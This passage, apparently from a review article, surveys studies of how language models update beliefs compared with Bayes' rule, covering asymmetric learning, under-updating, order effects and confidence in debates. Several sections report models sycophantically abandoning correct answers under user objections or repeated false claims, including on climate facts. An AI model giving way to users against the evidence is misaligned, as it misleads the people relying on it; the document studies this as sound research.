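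Copies told that they faced a highly skilled debater began with 63.9% confidence, much like the other copies, but rose by 6.7 percentage points instead of 11.1. Even models told that their chance of winning was exactly 50% became more confident. Most of their increase came between the opening speech and the rebuttal, and the later increase was not statistically significant.

### Learning from one's own choices

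*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tested how Claude v1.3 learns from wins and losses. The model chose repeatedly between two slot machines in each of four imaginary casinos. Each machine paid either 50 cents or nothing, with a fixed probability that the model had to learn. The prompt listed the results of its earlier choices.

The researchers summarised the model's behaviour with a standard learning rule from psychology:

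new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The learning rate, α, determines how far a surprising result changes a machine's estimated value. The researchers fitted one rate for better-than-expected results (0.87) and another for worse-than-expected results (0.10). If a machine's estimated value is 25 cents, a win raises it by about 22 cents, while a loss lowers it by 2.5 cents.

In a second task, the prompt also showed what the other machine would have paid. The asymmetry reversed for that machine, with the model learning more from bad results than from good ones. The model therefore learned more from results that supported its choice, whether they showed that its machine was good or that the alternative was bad. The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt attributed the plays to someone else.

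This need not be a mistake. Schubert and colleagues trained small networks to earn as much as possible in the same tasks, and the networks showed the same asymmetries. Someone trying to win money, rather than hold accurate beliefs, may do well to stay with a good machine after an unlucky loss. The learning rates are also inferred from choices, and the researchers warned that some other process could produce the same pattern. One possibility is a habit of repeating the last choice.

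Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) found similar persistence in newer models in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*. They gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 two options that each paid off 25% of the time. With the least random settings, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after about 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. The researchers attributed this to the models learning slowly and almost always choosing whichever option seemed better. But they fitted one learning rate for both wins and losses, so they did not test whether the models still learned less from losses than from wins.

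The way a task expresses its rewards can push behaviour in the other direction. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found in *Semantic Bandits* that negative rewards made models explore considerably more than equivalent positive ones. They suggest that models expect rewards on the scales common in their training text. Claude's small response to an outcome of zero dollars may therefore be weak evidence of how a model responds to a loss written as a negative number.

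### What separates resistance from overreaction?

The type of model cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o shows both patterns. It overreacted to opposing advice in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. When He and colleagues had it reason without a system prompt, it had significant positive slopes on opinions (0.067) and paper decisions (0.073), though almost none on forecasts. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but the conditions of the experiments seem to matter too:

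| Study | What arrives | What the model sees of its own record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues, answer hidden | Another model's answer, with its accuracy | Nothing | Confidence falls too far |
| Kumaran and colleagues, answer shown | The same | One letter | Depends on the model |
| Sadhu and colleagues | A fact that settles the question | Its earlier one-word answers | Too little revision |
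| He and colleagues, reasoning alone | Its own next step of reasoning | Its reasoning so far | Belief moves further the way it leaned |
| Prasad and Nguyen | An opponent's arguments | Its speeches for an assigned side | Confidence rises |
| Schubert and colleagues | Wins and losses | A list of its own choices | Wins count for more |

A visible record of what the model said earlier is the only factor that has been tested directly, with the question and the advice held constant. Because of choice-supportive bias, showing Gemma 3 12B its first answer more than halved how often it changed its mind after opposing advice. All the studies that found resistance left some record of this kind visible. But showing GPT-4o the letter of its first answer hardly affected its response to opposing advice. A page of the model's own arguments might have a stronger effect than a letter, but no one has tested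 this in the advice experiment.

There is also some direct evidence that it matters whose record the model sees. Gemma's bias and Claude's both disappeared when the prompt credited the choice to someone else. But both tests changed something else as well. In Claude's case, the other player's results did not count towards Claude's winnings.

Differences in the strength of the evidence could explain part of the contrast, even if a model updates the same way each time. Suppose every opposing message lowers a model's log-odds on its answer by 1.5. The model would overreact to sources that are less than 82% accurate and underreact to more accurate ones. If its confidence started at 0.90, it would fall to 0.67 and the model would keep its answer, even if the message stated a fact that should have reduced its confidence to zero.

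Gemma 3 12B responded strongly to the adviser's stated accuracy, so it did not behave this way. The models in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* came closer, since their responses changed far too little as the stated accuracy rose. None of these studies presented the same question with advice, an argument and a fact that all deserve the same weight, which would be necessary to separate the strength of evidence from its form.

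No one has isolated the effect of assigning a side, either. Prasad and Nguyen gave every model a side, so they had no neutral models for comparison. The debates run by He and colleagues also had assigned sides, but the study measured the judge's estimate of how likely the statement was after each speech, not the debaters' confidence.

The number of updates seems less important. In the debates, confidence had already risen by the second estimate, and *DERELAB* scores the response to each new fact separately, so models can resist without a long series of challenges. These studies did not properly test the effect of the number of updates, which would require comparing the same total evidence delivered all at once and in pieces.

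## How else does belief updating in models depart from Bayes' rule?

Some updating errors don't depend on whether the evidence agrees with the model. A model may update too little on both supporting and opposing evidence, or neglect its prior.

### Moving too little

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, a workshop paper from July 2025, compares a model's updates with what its own probabilities imply. One of its examples is about favourite novelists. The researchers first measured how likely a model was to complete "My favourite author is" with Jane Austen or with William Shakespeare. In separate runs, they measured how likely each name made a remark about preferring social observers, and how likely the remark made each name. These probabilities give two quantities:

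required update = log(P(remark | Austen) / P(remark | Shakespeare))

observed update = log(odds of Austen after the remark) − log(odds of Austen before it)

Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds between two options by the ratio of its likelihoods under each. If a model is three times as likely to produce a remark after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's, reading that remark should triple the odds of Austen over Shakespeare. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the updates the rule requires and the updates observed in the model. The researchers calculated it over 6,460 combinations, each with two options, a piece of evidence and an opening line of conversation, drawn from ten subjects.

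The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each family. The slope is how much the observed update grows when the required update grows by 1, so a perfect updater has a slope of 1.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 | 64.4% → 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 | 63.7% → 73.7% |
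| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 | 70.4% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 | 73.8% → 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 | 74.3% → 75.8% |

Larger models were more coherent, and across all the models tested, the coefficient correlated with the logarithm of parameter count at 0.906. But a high coefficient does not mean that the updates are the right size, because a model that always made half the required update would score a perfect 1. The slopes show that every model under-updated. If the largest Qwen model considered Austen and Shakespeare equally likely, evidence that should raise Austen's probability to 0.75 would typically raise it only to 0.63.

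Part of this shortfall comes from scatter in the data. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the observed updates' spread to the required updates' spread. The largest Qwen model had a correlation of 0.743, so its slope would have been only 0.743 even if its updates had been spread as widely as required. Dividing each slope by its correlation shows that the spread of the observed updates was between 50% and 74% of the required spread, so the updates were still too small, but by less than the slopes suggest.

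The required updates may also be exaggerated, because they depend on the probability of a whole phrase, which can change with details of wording that provide little evidence about the author. The slopes were flattest for the least likely phrases. The paper suggests a possible connection but does not explain it.

The models had been trained only to predict text, so their under-updating did not come from later training as assistants. They had at most about 14 billion parameters, and the trend with size may not continue in larger models. The paper notes that an earlier study found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but suggests that the study's measure, which was based on errors instead of correlation, may have penalised the more confident model.

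### Losing a strong prior

A model can also respond to evidence as if it had no prior belief. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches datasets for findings that surprise a language model. To measure a belief, the system repeatedly asks GPT-4o whether a hypothesis is true and uses the share of "true" answers. It then tests the hypothesis and asks again with the results in the prompt. It pools the answers from before and after the test to calculate the final belief.

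In a note added in February 2026, the researchers explain why they pool the answers instead of using only the second set. GPT-4o assigned a probability of 0.96 to the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan". After they showed it 25 supporting facts and 25 contradicting ones, its estimate fell to 0.51, while the pooled calculation gave 0.74. They concluded that the model's new estimate did not depend on its prior, only on the facts in the prompt.

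Bayes' rule could give a figure other than 0.74, depending on how the answers are weighted. The figure is roughly the average of 0.96 and 0.51 because the system collects the same number of answers before and after the evidence. The system has a setting for the weight of the second set, and counting that set twice would lower the figure to about 0.67.

If the facts on each side are equally strong and independent, they cancel out in log-odds and the belief should stay at 0.96. But an even split can itself be evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose 80% of known facts would support the hypothesis if it were true, and only half would if it were false. A random sample of 50 facts would be about 70,000 times more likely to split evenly if the hypothesis were false, so the belief should fall almost to zero. The researchers picked the facts to balance, which favours staying at 0.96, but GPT-4o may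 not have had that information.

Still, 0.51 is almost exactly the share of supporting facts in the list, which fits the researchers' explanation. If the facts cancel out, the weight on GPT-4o's prior was about 0.01 in log-odds. That would be an extreme case, since Kawada and Kellis found weights between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems. The result also comes from only one hypothesis and one model. Repeating the test with a hypothesis to which GPT-4o assigns a low prior would help check the explanation, because the final probability should again be near one half if the prior has no effect.

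### The order of the evidence

Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence leads to the same final belief whatever order it arrives in. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* tested whether language models behave this way, using trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A model played the court, received the evidence in three equal parts and decided after each part whether to convict. The prosecution order started with the most incriminating evidence, and the defence order was the reverse. Gemini-2.5-Pro had rated the strength of each item beforehand, and human raters largely agreed with its ratings. The models playing the court did not see them.

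All six models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5, convicted more often in the prosecution order. Conviction rates dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Both results persisted when the prompt included an instruction to follow Bayes' rule.

A small drop in belief can cause a sharp drop in convictions. If a model convicts whenever it considers guilt more likely than not, a fall in its probability of guilt from 0.55 to 0.45 is enough to reverse the verdict. Some of the drop in convictions may also be correct, because the items that pointed to innocence came late in the prosecution order. The drop is clearly a mistake only where the later evidence still pointed to guilt, since even weak evidence of guilt should raise the belief slightly.

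Another condition suggests that this was often the case. After the first part of the evidence in the defence order, GPT-5 convicted in 21.9% of cases when told to follow Bayes' rule, and in 39.8% when told to exaggerate the strength of all evidence. The rate also rose in the other five models, although exaggerating signs of innocence should have lowered it. If the models followed the instruction, they must have taken much of this evidence as a weak sign of guilt.

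Comparing the two orders avoids the problem, but only once the model has all the evidence. After the first part, GPT-5 convicted in 87.0% of cases in the prosecution order and 21.9% in the defence order. A large gap is correct at that stage because the model has seen different evidence in the two orders, but any gap after the third part violates Bayes' rule. The paper shows the final rates in a chart and attributes the difference to a bias towards early evidence, in which models discount weak later items that conflict with their first impression. That bias could explain a gap at the end, but not why conviction rates dropped so sharply before that, since discounted evidence should have little effect.

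The models took some account of how strong the evidence was. In trials where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the researchers could estimate the Bayesian posterior, and the larger models' stated beliefs correlated moderately with it.

### Updating over many rounds

A long conversation can contain far more than three pieces of evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tracked models' beliefs over more than three rounds of play. It tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three games in which a player has to infer something hidden. In the simplest game, both players repeatedly choose A or B, and the opponent is one of two types with different habits.

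Under Bayes' rule, if one type of player plays A 70% of the time and the other 30%, each A should move the log-odds by 0.847 towards the first type, as much as advice from a 70% accurate adviser. The twentieth A should move the log-odds as far as the first A.

The researchers measured the models' beliefs by asking them directly and by using linear probes, simple formulas that predict the hidden fact from the numbers inside a model just before it chooses its action. The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five tests. The exception was guessing a secret word in the party game The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a less precise kind of probe.

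Since the researchers fitted the probes to the true answers, some of this accuracy might have come from the probes instead of the models. To check, they fitted the same kind of formula to the raw record of the game. This formula identified the opponent's type little better than chance, so the models must have done some of the inference themselves.

In the early rounds, the probed beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones, but both followed it less closely later. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient of the probed beliefs fell below half its starting value by round 10 of the repeated game, and by the third turn in The Chameleon and a version of poker. In the repeated game, Llama's slope between required and observed updates began near 1 and later dropped below it, meaning its updates were about the right size at first and then too small.

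A model would behave this way if it tracked the average of what it had seen instead of the total. An opponent who plays A in 7 of 10 rounds has the same average as one who plays A in 70 of 100, but the longer record is much stronger evidence of type. Each new action adds as much to the total as the first did, but its effect on the average shrinks as the record grows. Sobotka and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that the opponent's first and most recent actions were the easiest to recover from inside Llama, so the model may also represent the middle of a long record less clearly.

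The models' choices poorly reflected their beliefs. In about 95% of the repeated games, the model would have earned more by choosing the best reply to its probed belief. One reason was that the models preferred the action labelled "A", even when the researchers changed the order of the options.

This gap matters for the advice experiment because Kumaran and colleagues measured Gemma's confidence using the probabilities of the answer itself. Those probabilities describe what Gemma was about to choose, so they could have missed a more stable estimate inside the model.

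### Textbook questions and forecasts

Large models can also give nearly rational answers. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models ten questions that psychologists had used to reveal errors in human beliefs, such as neglect of sample sizes and base rates, the gambler's fallacy and overconfidence. Each model answered every question 100 times. The prompt asked for a choice or estimate, a confidence between 0 and 1, a short explanation, and whether the reasoning was intuitive or analytical.

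The researchers classified each answer as rational, as the typical human mistake, or as neither. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five. Smaller and older models did worse. Gemini 1.5 Flash was mostly rational on five questions and Gemini 1.0 Pro on two.

These results are compatible with the overreaction to advice, because most of the questions don't require a model to revise a belief of its own. The question on confirmation bias, for example, tests which evidence someone would look for, not how much that evidence would change their mind. The base-rate question is the closest to Bayesian updating. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B answered it rationally every time, and Claude 3 Opus never did. But a base rate is a number to use in a calculation, whereas Gemma's prior about a latitude was its own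 uncertain judgment.

The questions are also well known, so the models may have learned the right answers from discussions of them. The twelve models date from 2022 to 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

A forecasting task was less open to memorisation. The researchers generated random series in which each value's distance from the average was a fixed share, ρ, of the previous value's distance, plus noise. They showed the models a chart of 40 values and asked for the next ones. If ρ is 0.2 and the last value is 50 above average, the best forecast is 10 above average. A model that behaved as if ρ were 0.6 would forecast 30 above average, giving the latest value too much weight.

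When forecasting one step ahead, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved as if ρ were close to its true value, while their smaller counterparts overestimated it, as people do. The large models also overestimated ρ when they forecast five steps ahead, and when they forecast one step ahead from a prompt that described the process in more detail, although that information should have helped.

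Bini and colleagues also told the models to think of themselves as rational investors. This instruction increased rational answers to the belief questions by only 3.3% on average. Like the instruction to follow Bayes' rule in the Old Bailey trials, it left most of the errors uncorrected.

### How the same model can under-update and over-update

A model that gives too little weight to new evidence can still overreact to disagreement if it gives even less weight to its prior. Take an imaginary updater that gives evidence a weight of 0.5 and its prior a weight of 0.4 whenever evidence arrives. In the notation used earlier, β is 0.5 and α is 0.4. Different tests would describe it very differently:

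| Test | Bayes' rule | This updater | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of observed against required updates | 1 | 0.5 | Under-updating |
| Balanced evidence, prior 0.96 | Stays at 0.96 | Falls to 0.78 | Neglect of the prior |
| Opposing advice, prior 0.80, adviser 70% accurate | Falls to 0.63 | Falls to 0.53 | Overreaction |
| Supporting advice, same prior and adviser | Rises to 0.90 | Falls to 0.73 | Movement in the wrong direction |

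After opposing advice, the model's confidence falls by 27 points instead of the 17 given by Bayes' rule, an overweighting ratio of 1.6. The advice itself shifts the log-odds by only half as much as it should, and the rest of the fall comes from the discounted prior. These weights do not describe Gemma 3 12B, whose confidence rose after supporting advice, but they show that the same rule can produce both a slope below 1 and an overweighting ratio above 1.

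Models that respond too little to a source's stated accuracy, like those in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, can over-update on weak sources and under-update on reliable ones.

However, a single weight on the prior cannot explain every result. A model that discounted its existing belief each time new evidence arrived would favour the latest evidence, but the courts in the Old Bailey trials seemed to favour the earliest. One difference is where the earlier belief came from. GPT-4o's belief about health and lifespan came from its training, and the 50 facts were in the prompt. In the trials, the early evidence was still in the prompt when the later evidence arrived. Models may discount beliefs from training but keep relying on earlier material that is still in the prompt, which would also fit Gemma's confidence in an answer that was visible to it.

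The tests also define the correct update differently. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient takes the strength of evidence from the model's own probabilities, while the advice experiment takes it from an accuracy stated in the prompt. A model could treat advice labelled "70% accurate" as stronger evidence than it is and still respond too weakly to evidence whose strength it has to judge itself. The two studies have no model in common, so they can't show whether any one model does both.

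## Is giving way to a user's objection the same thing?

In the latitude experiment, the prompt credited the advice to another language model and stated how often that model was right. A user who objects to a chatbot's answer usually doesn't say how often they are right, so the model has to estimate the user's reliability with its own answer in view. Many studies have found that models give way to such objections, but most counted changed answers without calculating how far the model's confidence should have moved.

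### From "Are you sure?" to repeated persuasion

Researchers began testing whether models give way to objections by asking follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" In 2023, Laban and colleagues challenged models' answers in their FlipFlop experiment and found that accuracy dropped.

Models can change their answers even when the user only asks them to reconsider. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2 questions about causes, logical fallacies and statistical puzzles, then wrote "Please think again carefully". GPT-4o kept most of its answers, but GPT-4-turbo and Mistral changed many of theirs and became less accurate overall.

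On the questions about causes and fallacies, which had two options each, only 36% and 32% of Mistral's changed answers were right, so about two thirds of the answers it gave up had been correct. The three models' first answers were right 62% to 70% of the time, so Mistral did little better than it would have by reversing answers at random.

The models answered at a temperature of 0, where repeating a question changes about 1% of answers, so the request to think again must have caused most of the switches. That request may hint that something is wrong. Pawitan and Holmes also tried a prompt that removes the hint by telling the model that they always ask for a second check, and found that the tendency to switch depended on the wording.

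Persuasion over several turns puts more pressure on a model. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and whether online posts were hateful. GPT-4o wrote up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer, using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each message, the researchers separately asked the model the original question again and read its answer from the token probabilities, to avoid mistaking a polite reply to the user for a change of belief.

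Their robustness score is 100% minus the share of questions on which a model started with the right answer and switched to the wrong one by the fourth message:

| Model | General knowledge | Medicine | Hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% |
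| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% |

Llama 3.2-3B gave up almost every correct answer, and 82.5% of its changes came after the first message. Larger models were not always more robust. On medicine and hateful posts, the larger Qwen model was much less robust than the smaller one.

Repeated objections from one person shouldn't count as objections from several people. If four independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time dispute an answer held at 0.95, confidence should fall to 0.39. If one such adviser makes the same objection four times, it should fall only to 0.89. A later message may deserve some extra weight if it contains a new argument. Treating repeated objections as independent can't explain why Llama 3.2-3B gave way so quickly, though it might contribute to the later switches in other models.

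Huang and colleagues also tested whether stating confidence helps a model keep its answer, just as repeatedly expressing an attitude can help people keep it. They asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. Average robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. Qwen 2.5-7B's robustness on hateful posts dropped from 61.1% to 4.9%. But Llama 3.2-3B became somewhat more robust, and so did Mistral 7B on general knowledge and medicine. The paper concludes that asking for confidence makes models more vulnerable, which held in two thirds of the combinations.

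This result also matters for measurement, because asking a model how sure it is may change how it responds to the next message. Measuring its confidence from token probabilities avoids this problem.

### Two studies of misinformation

A 2026 study in *Scientific Reports* tested seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In conversations that repeated false statements, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least likely, according to the University of Arizona News article *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*.

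DeepSeek-R1 appeared to be the most easily persuaded as the prompts became more argumentative, mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers could not reliably interpret. Its score is therefore poor evidence that argument changed its beliefs. The separate yes-or-no check that Huang and colleagues used would have reduced this problem.

All seven models were more susceptible on obscure topics. This is partly consistent with Bayes' rule, because a model should be less certain about an obscure topic and so more willing to defer. Some models also alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement during a conversation, which the researchers called reverberation. This is harder to justify, because if every message argues for the same claim, confidence in it may rise or stay the same but should not repeatedly rise and fall. However, a model close to 50% confidence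 could alternate in its answers through random sampling alone.

UNESCO and University College London reported a larger test in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, released at the COP31 climate summit in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* reports that the 15 models in one experiment answered straightforward climate questions correctly about 90% of the time, but that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users repeatedly disputed correct answers. All 15 sometimes gave up established facts, such as that carbon dioxide is the main driver of climate change.

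News accounts disagree about how quickly this happened. IBTimes UK reports that 80% of the switches to a wrong answer came at the first mild objection. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reports that the models abandoned correct facts 80% of the time when users mildly disagreed. The second account doesn't fit the other figures, because losing 80% of correct answers would have cut accuracy from 90% to 18%, a fall of 72 points.

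A fall of 31 to 35 points from 90% means the models lost 34% to 39% of their correct answers. If eight in ten of those losses came at the first objection, the models lost about 28% to 31% of their correct answers at that point. According to Hindustan Times, the researchers also presented plausible-sounding fabrications, so the user sometimes did more than disagree.

### What can a changed answer prove?

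A model that often switches its answer after an objection may still be rational, because people object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Let h be the chance that a user objects to a wrong answer and f the chance that they object to a right one. An objection should then lower the log-odds that the answer is right by log(h/f).

The same objection, such as "you are wrong", can justify different changes in confidence, depending on how often the user objects to right and wrong answers. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer. If the user objects to 40% of wrong answers but only 5% of right ones, an objection should lower the model's confidence to 33%, and the model should give up its answer. If the user objects to 40% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, confidence should fall only to 67%.

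In the latitude experiment, the adviser's stated accuracy fixed the ratio of how often the adviser would object to a wrong answer to how often they would object to a right one. For a 70% accurate adviser, that ratio was 70 to 30. In a chat, the model has to estimate both rates from what it can infer about the user. A model that gives way too easily might therefore be updating correctly but overestimating how accurate its users are.

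The ratio also doesn't determine which answer should replace the first one. Suppose a model gives its first answer a probability of 0.60 and each of four alternatives 0.10. A user objects without naming another answer, and is four times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. The first answer should fall to 0.27 and each alternative should rise to 0.18. The model should admit serious doubt, but its first answer is still the most likely answer.

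We can calculate how reliable a user would have to be to justify the switches in the climate experiment. This assumes that the models' confidence was well calibrated, that each question had two possible answers, and that the user's mistakes were independent of the model's. An ideal observer would then give up an answer only if its confidence in that answer was below the user's accuracy. Since 90% of answers were correct overall, the models can have held only a limited number with low confidence. If the user was right 70% of the time, an ideal observer could have lost at most 26% of its correct answers.

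Losing 34% to 39% of these answers would be justified only if the user were right at least 76% to 78% of the time. Even then, the models would have had to hold some answers with exactly that level of confidence and all the others with certainty, which would be unusual. So the models probably deferred too much, unless they had reason to think the people disputing basic climate science were well informed. The estimate is rough because it depends on the form of the questions and on the calibration of 15 different models.

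These experiments pushed models towards wrong answers. Being willing to reconsider helps when the first answer is a mistake, so a test that challenges only correct answers measures the harm it does and misses the benefit. In the Arizona study, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their errors when given a second chance. Tang and Lin account for both effects by comparing reversed right answers with reversed wrong ones.

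### Comparing a model with its own probabilities

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) took a different approach to separating reasonable deference from sycophancy, which is a shift towards a user's view because the user holds it. They compared each model with its own stated probabilities, so they did not need to know the right answer. The paper's 2026 revision covers six models.

The researchers first asked a model for the probability of an outcome X, such as a negotiation ending in agreement. They then introduced a piece of evidence E and asked how likely E would be if X were true and if X were false. Bayes' rule turns these three numbers into the probability the model should give to X after learning E:

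required posterior = P(E | X) P(X) / (P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X)(1 − P(X)))

If a model assigns X a prior of 0.50, and assigns E a 60% chance if X is true and a 30% chance if X is false, it should raise its probability for X to 0.67 after seeing E. A stated posterior of 0.80 would be 13 percentage points too high. This test measures only whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so either posterior could still be a bad forecast.

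Atwell and colleagues gave models three tasks: forecasting how a partly completed conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether behaviour was socially acceptable. For the first two, a GPT-5 model wrote scenarios intended to make a particular outcome more likely. For the third, the evidence was the country where the behaviour took place.

They asked for each posterior in three versions. One contained no opinion, another said that a named person believed X, and a third said "I believe" X. Comparing the last two helps separate the pull of an opinion from the pull of the user. The table gives the shifts in log-odds when models stated a single probability. The last column, which is not in the paper, converts the total shift into the accuracy of an independent adviser who would justify it on a two-option question:

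| Model | Shift from a third person's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's | Total shift | Accuracy that would justify the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 0.551 | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 0.641 | 65% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.294 | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.398 | 60% |
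| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.152 | 54% |

The user's opinion had a significantly larger effect than a third person's in every model. But in GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was only large enough to move a probability from 0.50 to about 0.52. Most of GPT-4o-mini's total shift appeared even when the opinion belonged to a third person. The two small Llama models showed almost no response to a third person but responded strongly to the user.

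These differences could be reasonable if users tend to know more than the strangers they mention. Wording matters too. When the researchers changed "believes" to "is pretty sure" in a smaller test on Llama 3.2-3B, the extra shift for the user was 0.86. A more confident speaker may deserve more weight. However, Atwell and colleagues suggest that quoting a third person may hint at the user's opinion, in which case the comparison would underestimate sycophancy.

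### Does the user's opinion make updating worse?

Atwell and colleagues also measured how far each stated posterior was from the required one. The typical error (root mean square) was between 0.20 and 0.45 when the prompt contained no opinion. Adding the user's opinion increased this error in four models and reduced it in two, by less than 0.06 in each case. Errors in combining the probabilities were therefore much larger than any average change caused by the user's opinion.

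The required posterior accounts for the evidence E but not for the user's opinion. If the evidence justifies a probability of 0.60 and a user who is right 70% of the time believes X, an ideal observer should reach 0.78. The measure would record this correct update as an 18-point error. To avoid this, the researchers would have to ask how likely the user would be to hold that opinion if X were true and if X were false, then include both answers in the calculation.

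The paper places more emphasis on a difference between two groups of cases. The user's opinion increased the error when a model had already moved too far towards X, and usually reduced it when the model had moved too little. The increase was guaranteed because the researchers selected cases in which the user's opinion had raised the model's probability of X, and raising a probability that is already too high makes the error larger. The increase is therefore not a separate finding about how models behave, but the difference between the groups does explain how sycophancy can hide an existing tendency to update too little.

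*BASIL* also leaves out cases where a user disputes an answer the model has just given. Its models respond to an opinion stated alongside the evidence, with no earlier answer of their own. In an ordinary chat, the model's earlier answer is visible, so choice-supportive bias can also affect the response.

### Is the asymmetry a form of sycophancy?

Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy, a tendency to please the adviser, does not explain their results, because it should make a model give too much weight to agreement as well as disagreement. Gemma 3 12B gave too much weight mainly to disagreement.

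The argument is weaker than it looks because agreement leaves little headroom. Imagine a sycophantic model that treats advice from a 70% accurate user correctly, then adds 1.0 in log-odds towards whatever the user said. In percentage points, this equal pull looks lopsided:

| Prior | Extra rise after agreement (points) | Extra fall after disagreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 12.7 | 20.0 |
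| 0.80 | 5.9 | 24.5 |
| 0.95 | 1.4 | 14.1 |

Studies that count changed answers can't detect excessive agreement, because a model that becomes too sure of its first answer still gives that answer.

Even allowing for headroom, sycophancy doesn't fully explain Gemma's results. At a prior of 0.80, this imaginary model would have overweighting ratios of 1.6 for supporting advice and 2.5 for opposing advice. Gemma's ratio for opposing advice was close to that, at 2.58, but its ratio for supporting advice was only 1.095. An equal pull towards every adviser could therefore produce Gemma's results only in combination with something else, such as a discounted prior.

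A simpler reason to doubt that Gemma was being sycophantic is that its adviser was another language model, and the prompt gave no opinion from the user. If sycophancy means deferring to a user because of who they are, Gemma's overreaction was not sycophancy. It could still count as sycophancy if Gemma treated the advice as a sign of what the user believed, much as Atwell and colleagues suggest for opinions from third parties. The experiment did not attribute the same advice to different sources, which could have tested this.

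Studies that varied the source give mixed results. In *BASIL*, users had more influence than third parties, but the models in Kawada and Kellis's experiment discounted their initial preferences less in response to users than to tools. Huang and colleagues found that attributing a message to a supervisor raised Mistral 7B's robustness on hateful posts from 45.5% to 75.4%, but lowered Llama 3.3-70B's robustness on general knowledge from 45.3% to 31.6%. A general tendency to please people in authority would not produce both changes.

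The *BASIL* data could help test whether models respond more strongly to disagreement than to agreement, and whether this happens only with users. The user always favours X, but the model's initial probability for X is sometimes above one half and sometimes below. Separating these cases would show whether users move the log-odds further when they disagree with the model than when they agree. Doing the same for third persons would show whether any asymmetry depends on the user. The paper reports only the shifts for all cases combined.

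## What could cause the overreaction to contradiction?

Kumaran and colleagues measured how strongly models react to opposing advice but did not test why. They suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential. Other explanations are also plausible. Models may rely on the prompt more than on what they learned in training, treat a reopened question as a sign that they made a mistake, or copy the habits of the people whose writing they learned from.

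When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, opposing advice from an adviser no more accurate than a coin toss could make it change an answer it held with 0.70 confidence. Supporting advice, however, raised its confidence by roughly the right amount. Any explanation of the overreaction has to account for both results.

### The prompt may outweigh stored knowledge

Gemma's belief about a city's latitude comes from its training, while the adviser's answer is in the prompt. If the model relied only on the prompt, it would ignore its prior, and its new confidence would depend only on the adviser's stated accuracy. With a prior of 0.90 and an adviser who is right 70% of the time, the results would be:

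| Updating rule | After support | After opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| No weight on the prior | 0.70 | 0.30 |

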